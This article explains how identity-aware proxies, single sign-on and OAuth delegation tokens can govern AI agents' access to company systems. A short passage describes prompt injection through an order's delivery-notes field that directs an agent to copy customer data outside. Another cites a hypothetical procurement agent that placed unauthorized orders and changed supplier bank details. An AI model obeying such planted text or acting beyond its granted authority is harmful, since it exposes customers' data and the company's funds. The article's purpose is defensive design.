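# Identity-aware proxies and single sign-on as controls on AI agent actions

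## What an identity-aware proxy does, and what changes when an AI agent uses it

An identity-aware proxy is a server that receives each request before the target system does, establishes who sent it, and allows or refuses it. Companies place these proxies, which vendors often call gateways, in front of internal websites, databases and administrative tools. They usually connect them to single sign-on, which lets people log in once at a central service, the identity provider, and has other systems accept that login as proof of who they are. The proxies were designed for employees using browsers. Some requests now come from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, and vendors have begun to adapt their proxies. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* (identity and access management) presented a version of Google's proxy for agents after the company's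 2026 cloud conference, when it was still in preview.

Suppose a company keeps its customers' orders in a live production database. Dana, an engineer, looks things up in it through an internal web console. She also starts a coding agent from a terminal on her laptop, and the agent can query the database while it looks for a bug. Another agent runs unattended every night, checks the day's orders and corrects broken records. The company wants one proxy to govern Dana and both agents.

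### One request, from login to log entry

In the morning Dana opens the console in her browser. Her request goes to the proxy, which finds no current login attached to it and sends her browser to the identity provider. There she types her password and confirms with a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The identity provider issues a signed statement about her, and the proxy reads it.

OpenID Connect is one of two common standards for that exchange. It adds identity to OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing access tokens, which are time-limited credentials that a system accepts in place of a password. OAuth alone gives an application limited access to something without telling it who logged in. Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, set out the sequence in five steps:

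1. The application that wants to rely on the login (here the proxy) sends a request to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider authenticates the user and obtains her consent.
3. It answers with an ID token, and usually with an access token as well.
4. The proxy can present that access token at a further address of the provider.
5. The provider returns more facts about the user.

The UN's telecommunication agency has since issued the specification as a Recommendation of its own, ITU's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (2025).

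The ID token is the signed statement, and its fields are called claims. Five claims are required: the issuer, an identifier for the user that the issuer never reassigns to anyone else, the audience (the application that may accept the token), the time of issue and the time of expiry. Other claims can record when the user logged in and by what methods, so that a proxy can distinguish a login with only a password from one that also used a one-time code. An example token in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* (OpenID Foundation, 2014) expires 1,000 seconds after issue, a little under 17 minutes. The provider signs the token, and the proxy checks the signature with a key it obtained in advance, so it can detect any change made in transit.

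SAML is older and writes its statements in XML. *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) V2.0 Technical Overview* (Ragouzis, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) traces the need for it to the fact that browsers never send one domain's cookies to another. Each vendor of sign-on software had therefore invented a proprietary way to carry a login across domains, and business partners with different products could not connect them. Under SAML, the identity provider sends the service provider an "assertion" about the user. In the paper's example, a typical assertion identifies the user as John Doe, gives his email address and records that he logged in with a password. The service provider then decides whether to let him in, based on its own policies.

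That last point reflects the distinction between authentication and authorization. Authentication establishes who someone is, and OpenID Connect's definition requires only "sufficient confidence" in the link between a person and an identity. Authorization determines what that person may do. Dana's token identifies her but doesn't establish whether engineers may use the production console.

To authorize a request, the proxy checks a set of rules. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google's Access Proxy did this for the company's own staff. The proxy identified the user and the device, then queried a separate Access Control Engine. Some rules applied to every service, such as one barring devices at a low trust tier from submitting source code. Others applied to a single service, such as one allowing vendors in a certain group to use a particular web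 application.

When the rules allowed a request, Google's proxy removed the user's credential before forwarding the request, so that the application behind the proxy could not replay the credential through it. The proxy and the application authenticated each other and encrypted their connection, so the application could trust the extra headers in which the proxy passed on facts such as the device's trust level. For each request, the proxy also logged part of the headers, the response code, the user, the device, and enough about how it evaluated the rules to reconstruct the decision afterwards. Dana's request for the console would produce the same kind of log entry.

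### The part that decides and the part that enforces

Google separated the component that made access decisions from the proxy that carried the traffic. These two roles are usually called the "policy decision point" and the "policy enforcement point". *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, uses both terms and credits the concepts to XACML, an earlier access control standard. In NIST's model, a policy decision point contains a policy engine, which grants, denies or revokes access and logs the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by sending commands to a policy enforcement point. The enforcement point sits in the path of the traffic and opens, monitors and eventually closes the connection. An identity-aware proxy is an enforcement point, and the decision may come from the same software or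 from a service elsewhere.

Keeping access decisions separate from the proxy is useful when a company has more than one system that controls access. Google's engine made decisions for the web proxy, the gateways that handled SSH (an encrypted protocol for remote command lines) and network access. When attackers could exploit an unpatched flaw in plug-ins shipped with the Chrome browser, Google added one high-priority rule that sent out-of-date browsers to a page with update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes.

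An enforcement point can control only the requests that pass through it, and only at the moment they pass. NIST compares it to airport security, where everyone past the checkpoint is treated as trusted and the checkpoint can impose nothing further on them. NIST advises shrinking that trusted area by moving the checks closer to the resource. An older principle, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to a protected resource. Putting a proxy in front of a database does not achieve this by itself, and Google Cloud's *Identity-Aware Proxy overview* says customers are responsible for configuring their firewalls and load balancers so that internal traffic cannot bypass the proxy.

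### From trusting the network to checking the request

Companies used to rely mainly on a firewall at the network's perimeter, and a machine inside it could reach a good deal simply because it was inside. Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014) argued that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has fairly easy access to the privileged intranet behind it, and that mobile devices and cloud services were making the perimeter harder to hold. Google therefore decided to do without a privileged intranet and moved its corporate applications onto the internet. As it limited employees' network-level access, most owners of internal applications turned to the Access Proxy as the fastest way to keep their services available. According to Google's *How BeyondCorp can help businesses be more productive*, the Identity-Aware Proxy that the company sells to cloud customers is based on the same model.

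The idea predates Google's version. NIST traces it through a US defense strategy called "black core" and the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicized the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the name "zero trust". A company that follows the model assumes that an attacker is already on its network, so a request from headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a café.

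### Admission to an application, and control of each command

Zero trust does not fully specify how much a single approval covers. NIST defines it in terms of decisions on each request, but one of its tenets is that companies grant access per session, and a session can include many commands. Another tenet is continual monitoring, with fresh authorization where policy requires it. In practice, proxies differ considerably in how much one approval covers.

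Many identity-aware proxies admit a user to an application and leave further checks to the application. Google Cloud describes its Identity-Aware Proxy as a central authorization layer for applications that users reach over HTTPS. Google's engineers found the limits of controlling only admission when they built the original, internal version. Routing remote desktop traffic through the proxy would have added too much delay, so the proxy checked each request to create a session but did not handle the traffic that followed. SSH traffic did pass through the proxy, but the proxy could not read the commands because SSH encrypts them from end to end.

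Google's rules distinguished web requests mostly by address. Cittadini and colleagues concede that this fails when two requests differ only in their body, though they thought Google could modify the proxy to handle such cases. Dana's console could easily be one. She might type a query that reads one order or a command that deletes the entire table, and her browser would send either to the same address, with the database command in the body. Google left rules as fine as "this user may modify that record" to the application behind the proxy and found that the combination worked well, but this approach depends on the application having good rules of its own.

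Other proxies read each command inside the session, and can allow one and refuse the next. To do this, a proxy must be able to parse the format the commands arrive in. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes as a consistent way for agents to find and use outside tools, data sources and services. Through MCP, an agent makes tool calls, each a structured request to perform one operation, such as running a query or sending a message. The tool's name and arguments sit in known places in the call, so a proxy can test them against a rule.

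Google describes a gateway that authenticates every request an agent sends, then decodes and inspects the MCP tool calls. According to Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview*, a rule can depend on the tool's name, whether the tool only reads, or the type of web request. Dana's company could then let her coding agent call a tool that reads orders but not one that changes them. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but they show what information a command-level proxy can use. A company needs this finer check much more if it wants to control agents than if it serves only people.

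### What an agent changes

Speed is the most visible change. Dana reads each result and thinks before she types the next query, but her agent doesn't need to pause. Hemrajani writes of agents that handle sensitive data at "machine speed", and Booth and colleagues say that the scale and range of automated actions could increase exponentially, though neither gives a measurement. At an agent's speed, an approval at the proxy that used to cover a morning's typing can cover thousands of commands, and a mistake may repeat many times before anyone looks at a log.

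A conventional script that corrected order records overnight could also have sent thousands of queries, but a programmer would have written them beforehand and a colleague could have reviewed them. An agent chooses its steps as it works. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to another party. Permission to process the records locally does not cover sending them to the service, and the finished report does not show which limits the assistant respected.

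Dana's agent has the same latitude. If she asks it why refunds are failing, it may read a log, query the payments table, or change a row to see what happens. This makes it hard to apply least privilege, the principle that anyone or anything should hold only the permissions its task requires, because nobody can list those permissions before the agent has chosen how to do the task. Booth and colleagues raise the open question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

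Text that an agent reads can also get it to follow someone else's instructions, which is called prompt injection. The text can arrive directly, in what a user types, or indirectly, in material the agent fetches while it works. If a customer filled the delivery-notes field of an order with an instruction to copy the customer table to an outside address, Dana would report it, but the nightly agent, which reads the field as part of its job, might follow it. The weakness, according to Zhou and Zhang, is that an agent takes in instructions and outside observations as one body of language, whereas conventional software separates its control logic from untrusted data.

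If the agent follows the instruction in the delivery note, the proxy receives a well-formed command from a correctly authenticated sender. The note had no authority to order anything, but the sender's identity doesn't show that the command came from it. The proxy can still refuse the command if a rule forbids that agent to export customer data. A proxy that only controlled access to the database could not block the command once it had let the agent in.

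An agent often uses whichever login is available. Dana's coding agent runs on her laptop under her account, so if she has already signed in to a command-line tool, the agent can call that tool and inherit her session. A device check may not distinguish the agent from Dana either. Google keeps each laptop's certificate in the operating system's key store so that command-line tools and background programs present the right device identity, and a local agent is one of those programs. The ID token can't distinguish them because OpenID Connect defines the end-user as a human participant, and none of the token's five required claims records whether that person or software sends the requests that follow.

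The proxy would authenticate the agent as Dana without error and log her name beside commands she never saw. This is impersonation, in which the agent acts with her credential and the database receives only her identity. Under delegation, the agent would act for her with a credential that names both of them. Zero trust does not rule this out. NIST counts software among the subjects that request access, and treats an approved subject as a combination of user, application and device. The proxy can use the application part only if something reliably identifies the agent.

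The nightly agent runs while Dana is asleep, so it has no person's session to inherit. Unattended software commonly runs under a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. More crudely, Google's Access Proxy could also switch off user authentication for requests without user credentials, such as those from a system fetching security updates. That is a reasonable exception for a program with one fixed task, but a much larger one for an agent that chooses its own tasks. A service account at least puts a name in the log, but if several jobs share the account, the name no longer identifies the agent. Google now offers agents an identity type separate from human identities and service accounts. Booth and colleagues list distinguishing agents from humans among the first things their project would explore.

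## Choosing whose identity the agent acts under

A proxy applies its rules to whatever identity arrives with a request, so the company has to decide which identity each agent will present. The four options are a person's own session or key, a service account shared with other agents, an identity of the agent's own, and a delegated credential that names both the agent and the person it works for. Dana's company has to choose for her coding agent and for the nightly agent. It will soon have to choose for another, because the customer support team wants an agent in its chat channel that answers questions about orders for anyone who asks.

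### The person's own session or key

If the coding agent runs under Dana's login, the database receives only her name. This needs no setup, and the agent can't reach anything Dana can't. When the company closes her account, the session the agent relies on ends too. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post about early agent deployments, describes the practice as common and concedes that it is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally.

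But the agent gets all of Dana's permissions, which are much wider than it needs to search for one bug. NIST adds that the practice undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a person can't credibly deny an action recorded under their name. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log can't show whether Dana or the agent acted.

A copied API key is riskier than a session. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends in place of a login. It doesn't prove who is sending it, so anyone who obtains the key can use it. NIST notes that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

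Letting an agent use Dana's login is easiest to defend for supervised coding, when she reads each command before it runs and the agent works on test data. NIST suggests confining a local agent to a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, which limits what the agent can access regardless of its login. Her login doesn't work for tasks that outlast her session. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with tasks that run for days or weeks. Some agents also have little alternative to impersonation. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's browser never calls the interfaces where a system could ask for a separate credential, and South considers its actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

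### A service account shared by several agents

When agents share a service account, the database receives the same name, such as "orders-batch", whichever agent sent the command. Jobs keep running when an employee goes on holiday or leaves. The company has one set of permissions to review and one credential to replace, and may well already have a suitable account.

The drawback of a shared account is that each agent gets the permissions needed for every job that uses it. If the nightly agent needs to correct orders and a reporting agent only needs to read them, the shared account lets the reporting agent change orders as well.

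*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a team in a hurry launches a procurement assistant on an existing service account with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent placed orders beyond its authority and changed supplier bank details during a data "fix". No named person is answerable for the agent. The example doesn't show how often such incidents happen, but every step in it follows from reusing an account that someone created for another purpose.

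Sharing an identity makes more sense when the agents are copies of one program with the same task, permissions and owner. The name "orders-batch" still identifies the job, though not the copy that sent a particular command.

### An identity of the agent's own

The company could instead register the nightly agent as "order-repair-agent". The database would receive that name, and the company could allow the agent only to correct orders, or suspend it without stopping other jobs. NIST wants companies to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates them. South expects companies to start with an "enhanced service account", whose token also records the agent's model, provider and version. The company could then, for example, refuse changes from a version that nobody has tested.

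However, the name can refer to several things. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review of standards by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, separates the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configuration of instructions, tools and credentials) and the workload (one running process). Two deployments of the same weights share a model identity even if they have different instructions, and one agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once.

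Technology for identifying workloads is the most mature. SPIFFE is a standard for giving running software a verifiable identity. SPIRE, a program that implements it, checks properties of a process and then issues it a short-lived signed document to present to other systems. As Otsuka and colleagues point out, the document proves that a trusted process is on the connection but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a stricter version, which ties the identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model and checks it at every critical operation. This would detect an altered agent, but not the nightly agent acting on an instruction in a delivery note, because its code and model would be unchanged.

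Giving an agent its own identity suits unattended work. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee, ordering hardware from one department and enrolling the person in benefits through another. The agent has to log in to each system when the person who started the task is no longer there. Because its credential keeps working for that long, the credential is also worth stealing.

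The name "order-repair-agent" doesn't identify who asked for the work. That hardly matters at night, when a schedule starts the job. But if Dana could give the same agent instructions, she could ask it for a record she isn't allowed to read, and the database would check only the agent's permissions.

### Delegation that names both

South's main recommendation is that agents stop impersonating users and act under explicit delegation. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, also known as RFC 8693, is an internet standard from 2020 under which a program trades one token for another, and it provides for both impersonation and delegation. If Dana's agent impersonates her, the body of its token might look like this, leaving out the times of issue and expiry:

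```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "orders.read"
}
```

The issuer ("iss") is the company's identity provider, the audience ("aud") is the database, and the subject ("sub") is Dana. The scope lists what the holder may do. Dana's own console could send an identical token. Under delegation, the provider adds one claim:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
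  "aud": "orders-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "orders.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent"
  }
}
```

"Act" is short for actor. The subject is still Dana, and the actor is the agent using Dana's authority. South notes that some systems instead put the agent in the "azp" (authorized party) claim. The identity provider signs the whole token, so the agent can't delete the "act" claim to pass as Dana.

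A proxy that reads only "sub" ignores the extra claim and treats the two tokens alike. A proxy that reads both claims can require that Dana and her agent each have permission. If Dana may delete orders but coding agents may only read them, her agent can only read them. The proxy can also log both names.

Older databases often can't interpret such a token. South suggests a gateway in front of them can exchange it for the simple key they expect. The database then receives only the gateway's key, and only the gateway's log contains both names.

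Delegation suits an agent that works for one identifiable person, including a coding agent with access to production. It suits the nightly agent less well because nobody requests each run, so putting Dana in "sub" would attribute to her a job she didn't start.

The support team's agent fits none of the four arrangements cleanly. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salaries because the officer can, and it may reveal them to everyone in the channel. Delegation from whoever asks the question has the same weakness, since the other members also read the answer. The agent should use only the permissions that all members share. However, OAuth represents one user's grant at a time, and South found no popular protocol for agents that serve a group.

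Until one exists, the company could give the support agent its own identity and limit it to data that every member of the channel may see. That is safe as long as someone adjusts the permissions when the membership changes. Rules based on each member's attributes could determine this shared access automatically, though South warns that they are complex to implement.

### When one agent hands work to another

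Coding agents often start other agents for parts of a task. Suppose that Dana has allowed her coding agent to change orders, and it starts a search agent to look for failed refunds. RFC 8693 records the handover by placing one "act" claim inside another:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "orders-database",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "orders.read orders.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-agent",
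    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the search agent, which is making the request, and the inner one is the coding agent that gave it the work. The "act" claims record who took part, so an investigator could follow the chain back to Dana. The search agent only needs to read, but its token still permits it to write because nobody has removed any permissions from "scope".

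The nested names don't restrict the search agent indirectly either. RFC 8693 requires the receiving system to base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. If the company later barred coding agents from writing, a proxy following the standard would not apply that rule to this token, because the current actor is the search agent.

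Narrowing the permissions at each handover is a separate step, which South calls "scope attenuation". With token exchange, the coding agent asks the authorization server (the service that issues access tokens, here the company's identity provider) for a token with fewer permissions and gives it to the search agent. The server can refuse to widen a scope, and the company can change the policy in one place, but each handover takes longer. Two other token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works across loosely connected systems, but the tokens are harder to revoke because the issuer may not have a record of all of them. South suggests limiting some credentials to a fixed number of operations, which limits the damage if they are revoked late.

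Inside one company, the database can trust the chain because the company's own identity provider signed it, but a chain that crosses into another company has no such common authority. Otsuka and colleagues regard the lack of a deployed standard for verifying multi-step chains as the central gap in accountability. NIST mentions one candidate, a specification under development called Transaction Tokens. It would carry authorization details along a chain of calls and help ensure that permissions shrink along the way.

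### How far the standards go

South concluded in October 2025 that existing OAuth methods work well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and its user is present, but may fall short when the agent crosses organizations, works long after the user has left, or serves several people. In a March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) wrote that a proper assessment of agent security must ask how agents authenticate and how their actions can be traced to a responsible party.

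Otsuka and colleagues drew on about 80 sources and graded the main standards by how well they serve agents. They rate SPIFFE, along with the related WIMSE effort, as available for production use, although it covers identity but not permissions. They rate OAuth 2.0 "partial" because it handles one step of delegation well but not several. SAML fails because it assumes a person with a browser session. No standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity, and they conclude that identity systems for agents need a design from first principles.

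Their grades don't support such a broad conclusion for a company like Dana's. People there can keep signing in through SAML while agents get their credentials another way. The company has one identity provider, and most of its delegation takes a single step, which the reviewers say OAuth handles. Their case is stronger for long delegation chains that cross company boundaries. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST's Ryan Galluzzo described a community divided over whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, with the larger group favoring adaptation.

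Galluzzo was summarizing responses to a NIST project that began with a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues. Booth and colleagues asked what an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. They also asked how to handle delegation and how to connect an agent's actions to a human's authorization. The project was to focus on agents inside companies and leave aside those from untrusted outside sources. Galluzzo said NIST received about 650 responses by email and has since decided to study consumer uses as well.

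After the August post, NIST published a summary of the comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October and set out ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and humans should take part when the stakes rise. Companies should also keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log it can't alter.

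Those principles favor giving the agent its own identity, with delegation when it acts for someone, over either kind of shared credential. They are a starting point, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. NCCoE, the NIST center that runs the project, was still soliciting comments in November 2026, now on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products and, at the end, a practice guide with example builds. A company choosing now can work from the principles but has no tested design from NIST.

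### Teleport's delegated identity

Some vendors already sell versions of delegation. In June 2026, Teleport, whose software controls access to servers and databases, announced a feature called Delegated Identity as part of the public beta of its Beams product. Help Net Security's *Teleport adds LLM Proxy and Delegated Identity to secure AI agent actions* relays the vendor's account. A human operator or another agent defines an agent's permissions and the infrastructure it may reach. The agent then receives an identity with those permissions for one specific task, instead of broad inherited credentials or standing access. Teleport says that it records all activity and ties it to the identity and the task, and that other agents analyze the record.

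For Dana's company, this would mean giving the coding agent read access to the orders database while it looks for the bug. The benefit, according to Teleport, is that any damage from a misbehaving agent would stay within that grant. Tying the log to a task would also distinguish between the several tasks Dana may give the same agent in one day, which the "sub" and "act" claims don't do.

The announcement contains no test results. It doesn't specify whether an agent can delegate only permissions it already holds, which would determine whether access narrows along a chain of agents. A buyer would need to test this by giving one agent read access, having it delegate write access to a second, and checking whether the system refuses.

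### The case against an identity for every agent

One drawback of giving every agent its own identity is that the directory grows, and someone must review the permissions of each new entry. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. The figure covers all non-human identities, not just agents, so it shows how large these directories were before most companies had many agents.

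Many agents also exist too briefly for conventional registration. The search agent might run for 20 seconds. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity organization, tried to extend its existing risk framework to agents and found that it needed a separate one. Agents can last for seconds or indefinitely, and people can copy them at scale. Otsuka and colleagues add that unless an instance is tied to particular hardware, nobody can ensure that it is unique, because anyone with the model's weights can run another copy.

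The other difficulty is keeping track of who is responsible for each identity. Kantara's list of risks includes identities that remain after a company has retired the agent, dormant credentials that an attacker could exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains new capabilities while its level of trust and authorization stays the same. A company that creates thousands of identities and loses track of who is responsible for them may end up less secure than one with a few well-kept service accounts.

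Advocates of separate identities can answer the first two objections by pointing out that an identity doesn't have to be a permanent directory entry. The company can register "search-agent" once and have software issue each running copy a short-lived credential with its own instance number. SPIFFE works much like this, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it distinguishes simultaneous instances without enrolling each one. NIST also says that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials. The directory then grows with the number of kinds of agent, but the logs still have to keep the instance numbers so that people can tell the copies apart later.

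A company can also govern sub-agents through the agent or person that started them. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes AgentPass, a gateway from security company Hypr that links each agent to a human supervisor and limits it to tools that the supervisor's role allows. Administrators can apply the same policies to sub-agents that coding tools launch. Hypr says, however, that routing and blocking work on macOS, while Windows 11 support focuses on reporting what agents do.

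Ownership of agents is harder to automate. Companies already use SCIM, a standard for creating and removing user accounts across many systems, to close employees' accounts when they leave. South describes a draft extension that would give agents their own type of record, listing owners and group memberships, so that deleting the record could remove the agent's access everywhere. Bradshaw wants a named sponsor for each agent. Both proposals let the company record who is responsible for an agent, but a manager still has to find a replacement when that person changes jobs.

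A separate entry is therefore most worthwhile when an agent needs different permissions, has a different owner, or might have to be shut off separately. Dana's company could manage with four entries: the coding agent and its search agent, which act for whoever starts them, and the nightly and support agents, which act under their own names. A hundred engineers could use the coding agent without a fifth entry, because "sub" would contain each engineer's name.

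## Getting from a person's sign-in to a token the agent can use

Dana's coding agent has to read customers' reports of failed refunds in a bug tracker that another company hosts. The tracker offers an MCP server, a program through which agents can use its tools. The identity provider at Dana's company can issue tokens for the company's own database, but only the tracker's operator can issue them for the tracker. The agent therefore has to use Dana's morning login to get a token from the operator's authorization server.

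### A connection the identity provider never sees

That token usually comes from a consent screen. The agent runs in a program called the client, which handles its connections. The client opens the tracker's login page in Dana's browser, and the tracker sends her to the company's identity provider to sign in. The tracker then asks her whether the client may read and change issues on her behalf. She clicks "Allow", and the tracker gives the client an access token.

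The identity provider logs only that Dana signed in to the tracker, just as it would if she had opened the tracker to read a bug report herself. SC Media's *No more blind trust* quotes Aaron Parecki, director of identity standards at Okta, calling this a "massive blind spot". A few applications show administrators which agents have access, but most don't, and nobody collects the information in one place. Parecki has an interest in the problem because Okta sells a remedy, but the gap follows from how OAuth works. The tracker grants the client access directly, so the identity provider has no record of the grant.

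The company can't apply one policy to connections it can't see. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project points out that employees can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. According to its *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, when someone leaves, an administrator has to revoke their access at each service separately.

### From Dana's login to the tracker's token

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes a way to bring the identity provider into that connection. The grant, ID-JAG for short, is a signed statement that the client trades for an access token. (JWT stands for JSON Web Token, the format of the tokens shown earlier.) Before the client can use the grant, the tracker must already accept the company's single sign-on, the client must be registered with both the identity provider and the tracker, and an administrator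 must have allowed the client to act for users at the tracker.

Dana signs in to the client through the identity provider, and the client keeps the ID token it receives. The client can't use that token to access the tracker, because the token's audience is the client.

The client sends the ID token to the identity provider and requests an assertion addressed to the tracker's authorization server. It lists the scopes it is requesting and authenticates with its own credential. The provider checks that the ID token is valid and that its audience is the client presenting it. Without the audience check, a client that obtained ID tokens from another site, such as a lunch-ordering site, could act for people who had never signed in to that client.

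The provider then applies the company's policy, which can depend on Dana's groups, her role and the conditions of her login. It can refuse, grant fewer scopes than the client requested, or require a stronger login first. If it agrees, it signs an assertion like this one, with short names in place of the web addresses that real systems use:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "tracker-authorization",
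  "client_id": "coding-app",
  "resource": "tracker-mcp-server",
  "scope": "issues.read",
  "jti": "a7f31c",
  "iat": 1790000000,
  "exp": 1790000300
}
```

The "jti" claim uniquely identifies the assertion, and the last two claims make it valid for 300 seconds. The client presents the assertion to the tracker's authorization server and authenticates again, this time with the credential it registered there. The server validates the assertion, applies its own rules and returns an access token, which the client uses to call the MCP server. Dana sees no consent screen. The MCP server needs no relationship with her company's identity provider, because it only has to recognize tokens from its own authorization server.

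The tracker's authorization server has several things to check before it issues the token:

| What the server checks | What could happen if it didn't |
|---|---|
| The token's type is ID-JAG | The server might accept another kind of token from the same provider, such as an ID token |
| The issuer is this customer's own identity provider, and the signature is valid | Another customer's provider could sign an assertion for "dana" and open her account |
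| The audience is this authorization server | An assertion that the company approved only for its wiki could also open the tracker |
| The client in the assertion is the client presenting it | Other software that copied the assertion could redeem it under its own registration |
| The assertion has not expired | An old assertion would keep producing access tokens after the company changed its policy |

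The issuer check is easy to get wrong on a service with many customers. A valid signature proves which provider signed the assertion, but each provider should be able to vouch only for its own company's staff. Anthropic, the developer of the AI assistant Claude, tells server operators to keep a separate list of trusted issuers for each customer and to reject an assertion from any other issuer, even if its signature is valid.

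The server also has to match "dana" to an account. MCP's documentation recommends using the subject claim as the main identifier and the email address as a fallback for accounts created before the company adopted this method. The fallback needs care because a company may give a departed employee's email address to someone new, which doesn't happen with subject identifiers.

Parecki and colleagues let the client submit an unexpired assertion again to get a new access token. They advise that the tracker not issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. Once the assertion expires, the client has to return to the identity provider, which can then apply the current policy.

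This method is for connections between separately administered systems. Parecki and colleagues forbid an identity provider from accepting its own assertion and issuing an access token for the same domain, because this could unintentionally widen access. The orders database trusts the company's identity provider directly, so Dana's agent can use the ordinary token exchange from the previous section.

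### Four thousand consent screens

If 500 employees each connect one client to eight MCP servers, they face 500 × 8 = 4,000 consent screens in total. If the identity provider handles the connections, they face none. Employees sign in to the client, as they would anyway, and an administrator approves the eight servers. A ninth server would add one approval instead of 500 screens. Servers that don't support this method still need consent screens, so if three of the eight don't, 3 × 500 = 1,500 screens remain.

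Fewer prompts may also be safer. Tabata and Obuchi (2026) argue in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* that constant requests lead people to approve access blindly. They don't measure the effect, but employees probably read their eighth approval screen less carefully than their first.

On the other hand, a consent screen limits what an agent can reach, if only because people don't connect tools they don't need. Dana might have connected her agent to only two of the eight servers. If the administrator enables all eight for everyone, her agent can use all of them from her first login, and an instruction hidden in a bug report could get it to misuse any of them. The company can avoid much of this risk by approving each server only for the groups that need it.

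### An unfinished draft and a stable extension

ID-JAG is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The group's first version, Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell's *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (2025), is dated 8 September. The version of 21 May 2026 expires on 22 November unless the group replaces it, and the IETF warns that drafts can change at any time.

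On 18 June 2026 the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project declared its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable. The extension uses ID-JAG for the steps above. Developers can build on the extension now, although the ID-JAG draft it depends on might still change. The draft calls the general pattern Cross App Access, which is also Okta's name for its implementation.

The announcement named Okta as the first supported identity provider, and Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, as the clients. It listed seven services whose servers supported the extension, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. Anthropic's June instructions to server developers, however, described its side as a beta with a waiting list. In July, *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, by Posta, Pathan and Kobler, described Okta's support as "early-access"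 and listed six of the seven services as still working on theirs. Zuplo, which sells gateways for agent traffic, expected Okta's customers to begin getting supported applications through Okta's catalog in August.

Companies that use Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, will have to wait longer. In July, Keycloak had experimental support for accepting the assertions, and support for issuing them was still in progress. In September, Tabata and Obuchi, who contribute to Keycloak, reported that the project still advised against using the feature in production.

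Dana's company should test its own combination of identity provider, client and server authorization service before relying on any of these lists. The extension works only if all three support it, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) group that coordinates adoption acknowledges, and clients never enable it by default. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP's July release as hardening authorization. After that release, the documentation also changed how a client declares support for the extension. The client now does so in every request instead of once when opening a connection. If Dana still sees a consent screen after an administrator has enabled the tracker, her client may not support the extension.

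### The client's name is not the agent's

The assertion identifies Dana in "sub" and her client software in "client_id", but it doesn't necessarily identify the agent. If she runs two agents in the same application, one to find bugs and one to summarize them, the tracker receives the same two identifiers from both.

The draft allows the optional "act" claim from the previous section to name the agent, but doesn't define how to use it. A client may send the identity provider a second token that identifies the agent. Parecki and colleagues leave it to future extensions to specify how the provider should validate that token and whether the assertion should name the agent. They warn that a client could combine Dana's genuine login with a token for an unrelated agent and so overstate that agent's authority. They also write that the client's identity is "not a substitute for actor identity".

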